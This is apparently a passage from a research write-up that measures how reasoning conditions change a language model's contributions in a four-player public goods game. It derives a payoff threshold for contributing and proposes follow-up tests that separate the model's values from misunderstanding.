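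Comparing only the direct and neutral conditions would suggest that reasoning lowers contributions by 30 percentage points. Restating the rules accounts for 6 of those points, leaving 24 for reasoning about the decision. The neutral result is much closer to the self-interested result than to the other-regarding one, which suggests that the model's unguided reasoning is mostly about its own payoff, as in the plan that GPT-4o wrote for itself. If contributions after neutral reasoning had been near 84%, reasoning would have seemed to make the same model more generous.

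The 49-point gap between the self-interested and other-regarding conditions shows how easily an instruction can steer the model. The neutral condition is the better guide to the model's own values, which the gap doesn't measure.

Changing the payoffs would help to separate values from misunderstanding. Let m be the factor by which contributions grow in a group of four. A player who contributes one unit loses 1 − m/4, and the other three together gain 3m/4. An agent with weight w on others therefore contributes if

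m > 4 / (1 + 3w)

The switching point is m = 2 with w = 1/3 and m = 2.5 with w = 0.2. A purely selfish agent contributes only when m is above 4, where the game becomes a harmony game. If a model keeps its points even at m = 5, it has misunderstood the game or wants to finish ahead of the others. If reasoning moves the switching point from 2 to 2.5 and the model always contributes at m = 5, a lower weight on others becomes a more plausible explanation. Telling the model what the other players have already contributed would then help rule out distrust.

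Half of the scenarios in a fuller test should be decisions like the bonus, where the model has nothing to gain. Telling it to consider its own interests makes no sense there, so the researcher can ask it to reason about either what each person achieved or what each person needs. If Chen's share after neutral reasoning is close to his share after reasoning about achievements, the model's default reasoning probably gives his illness little weight, even if it mentions it.
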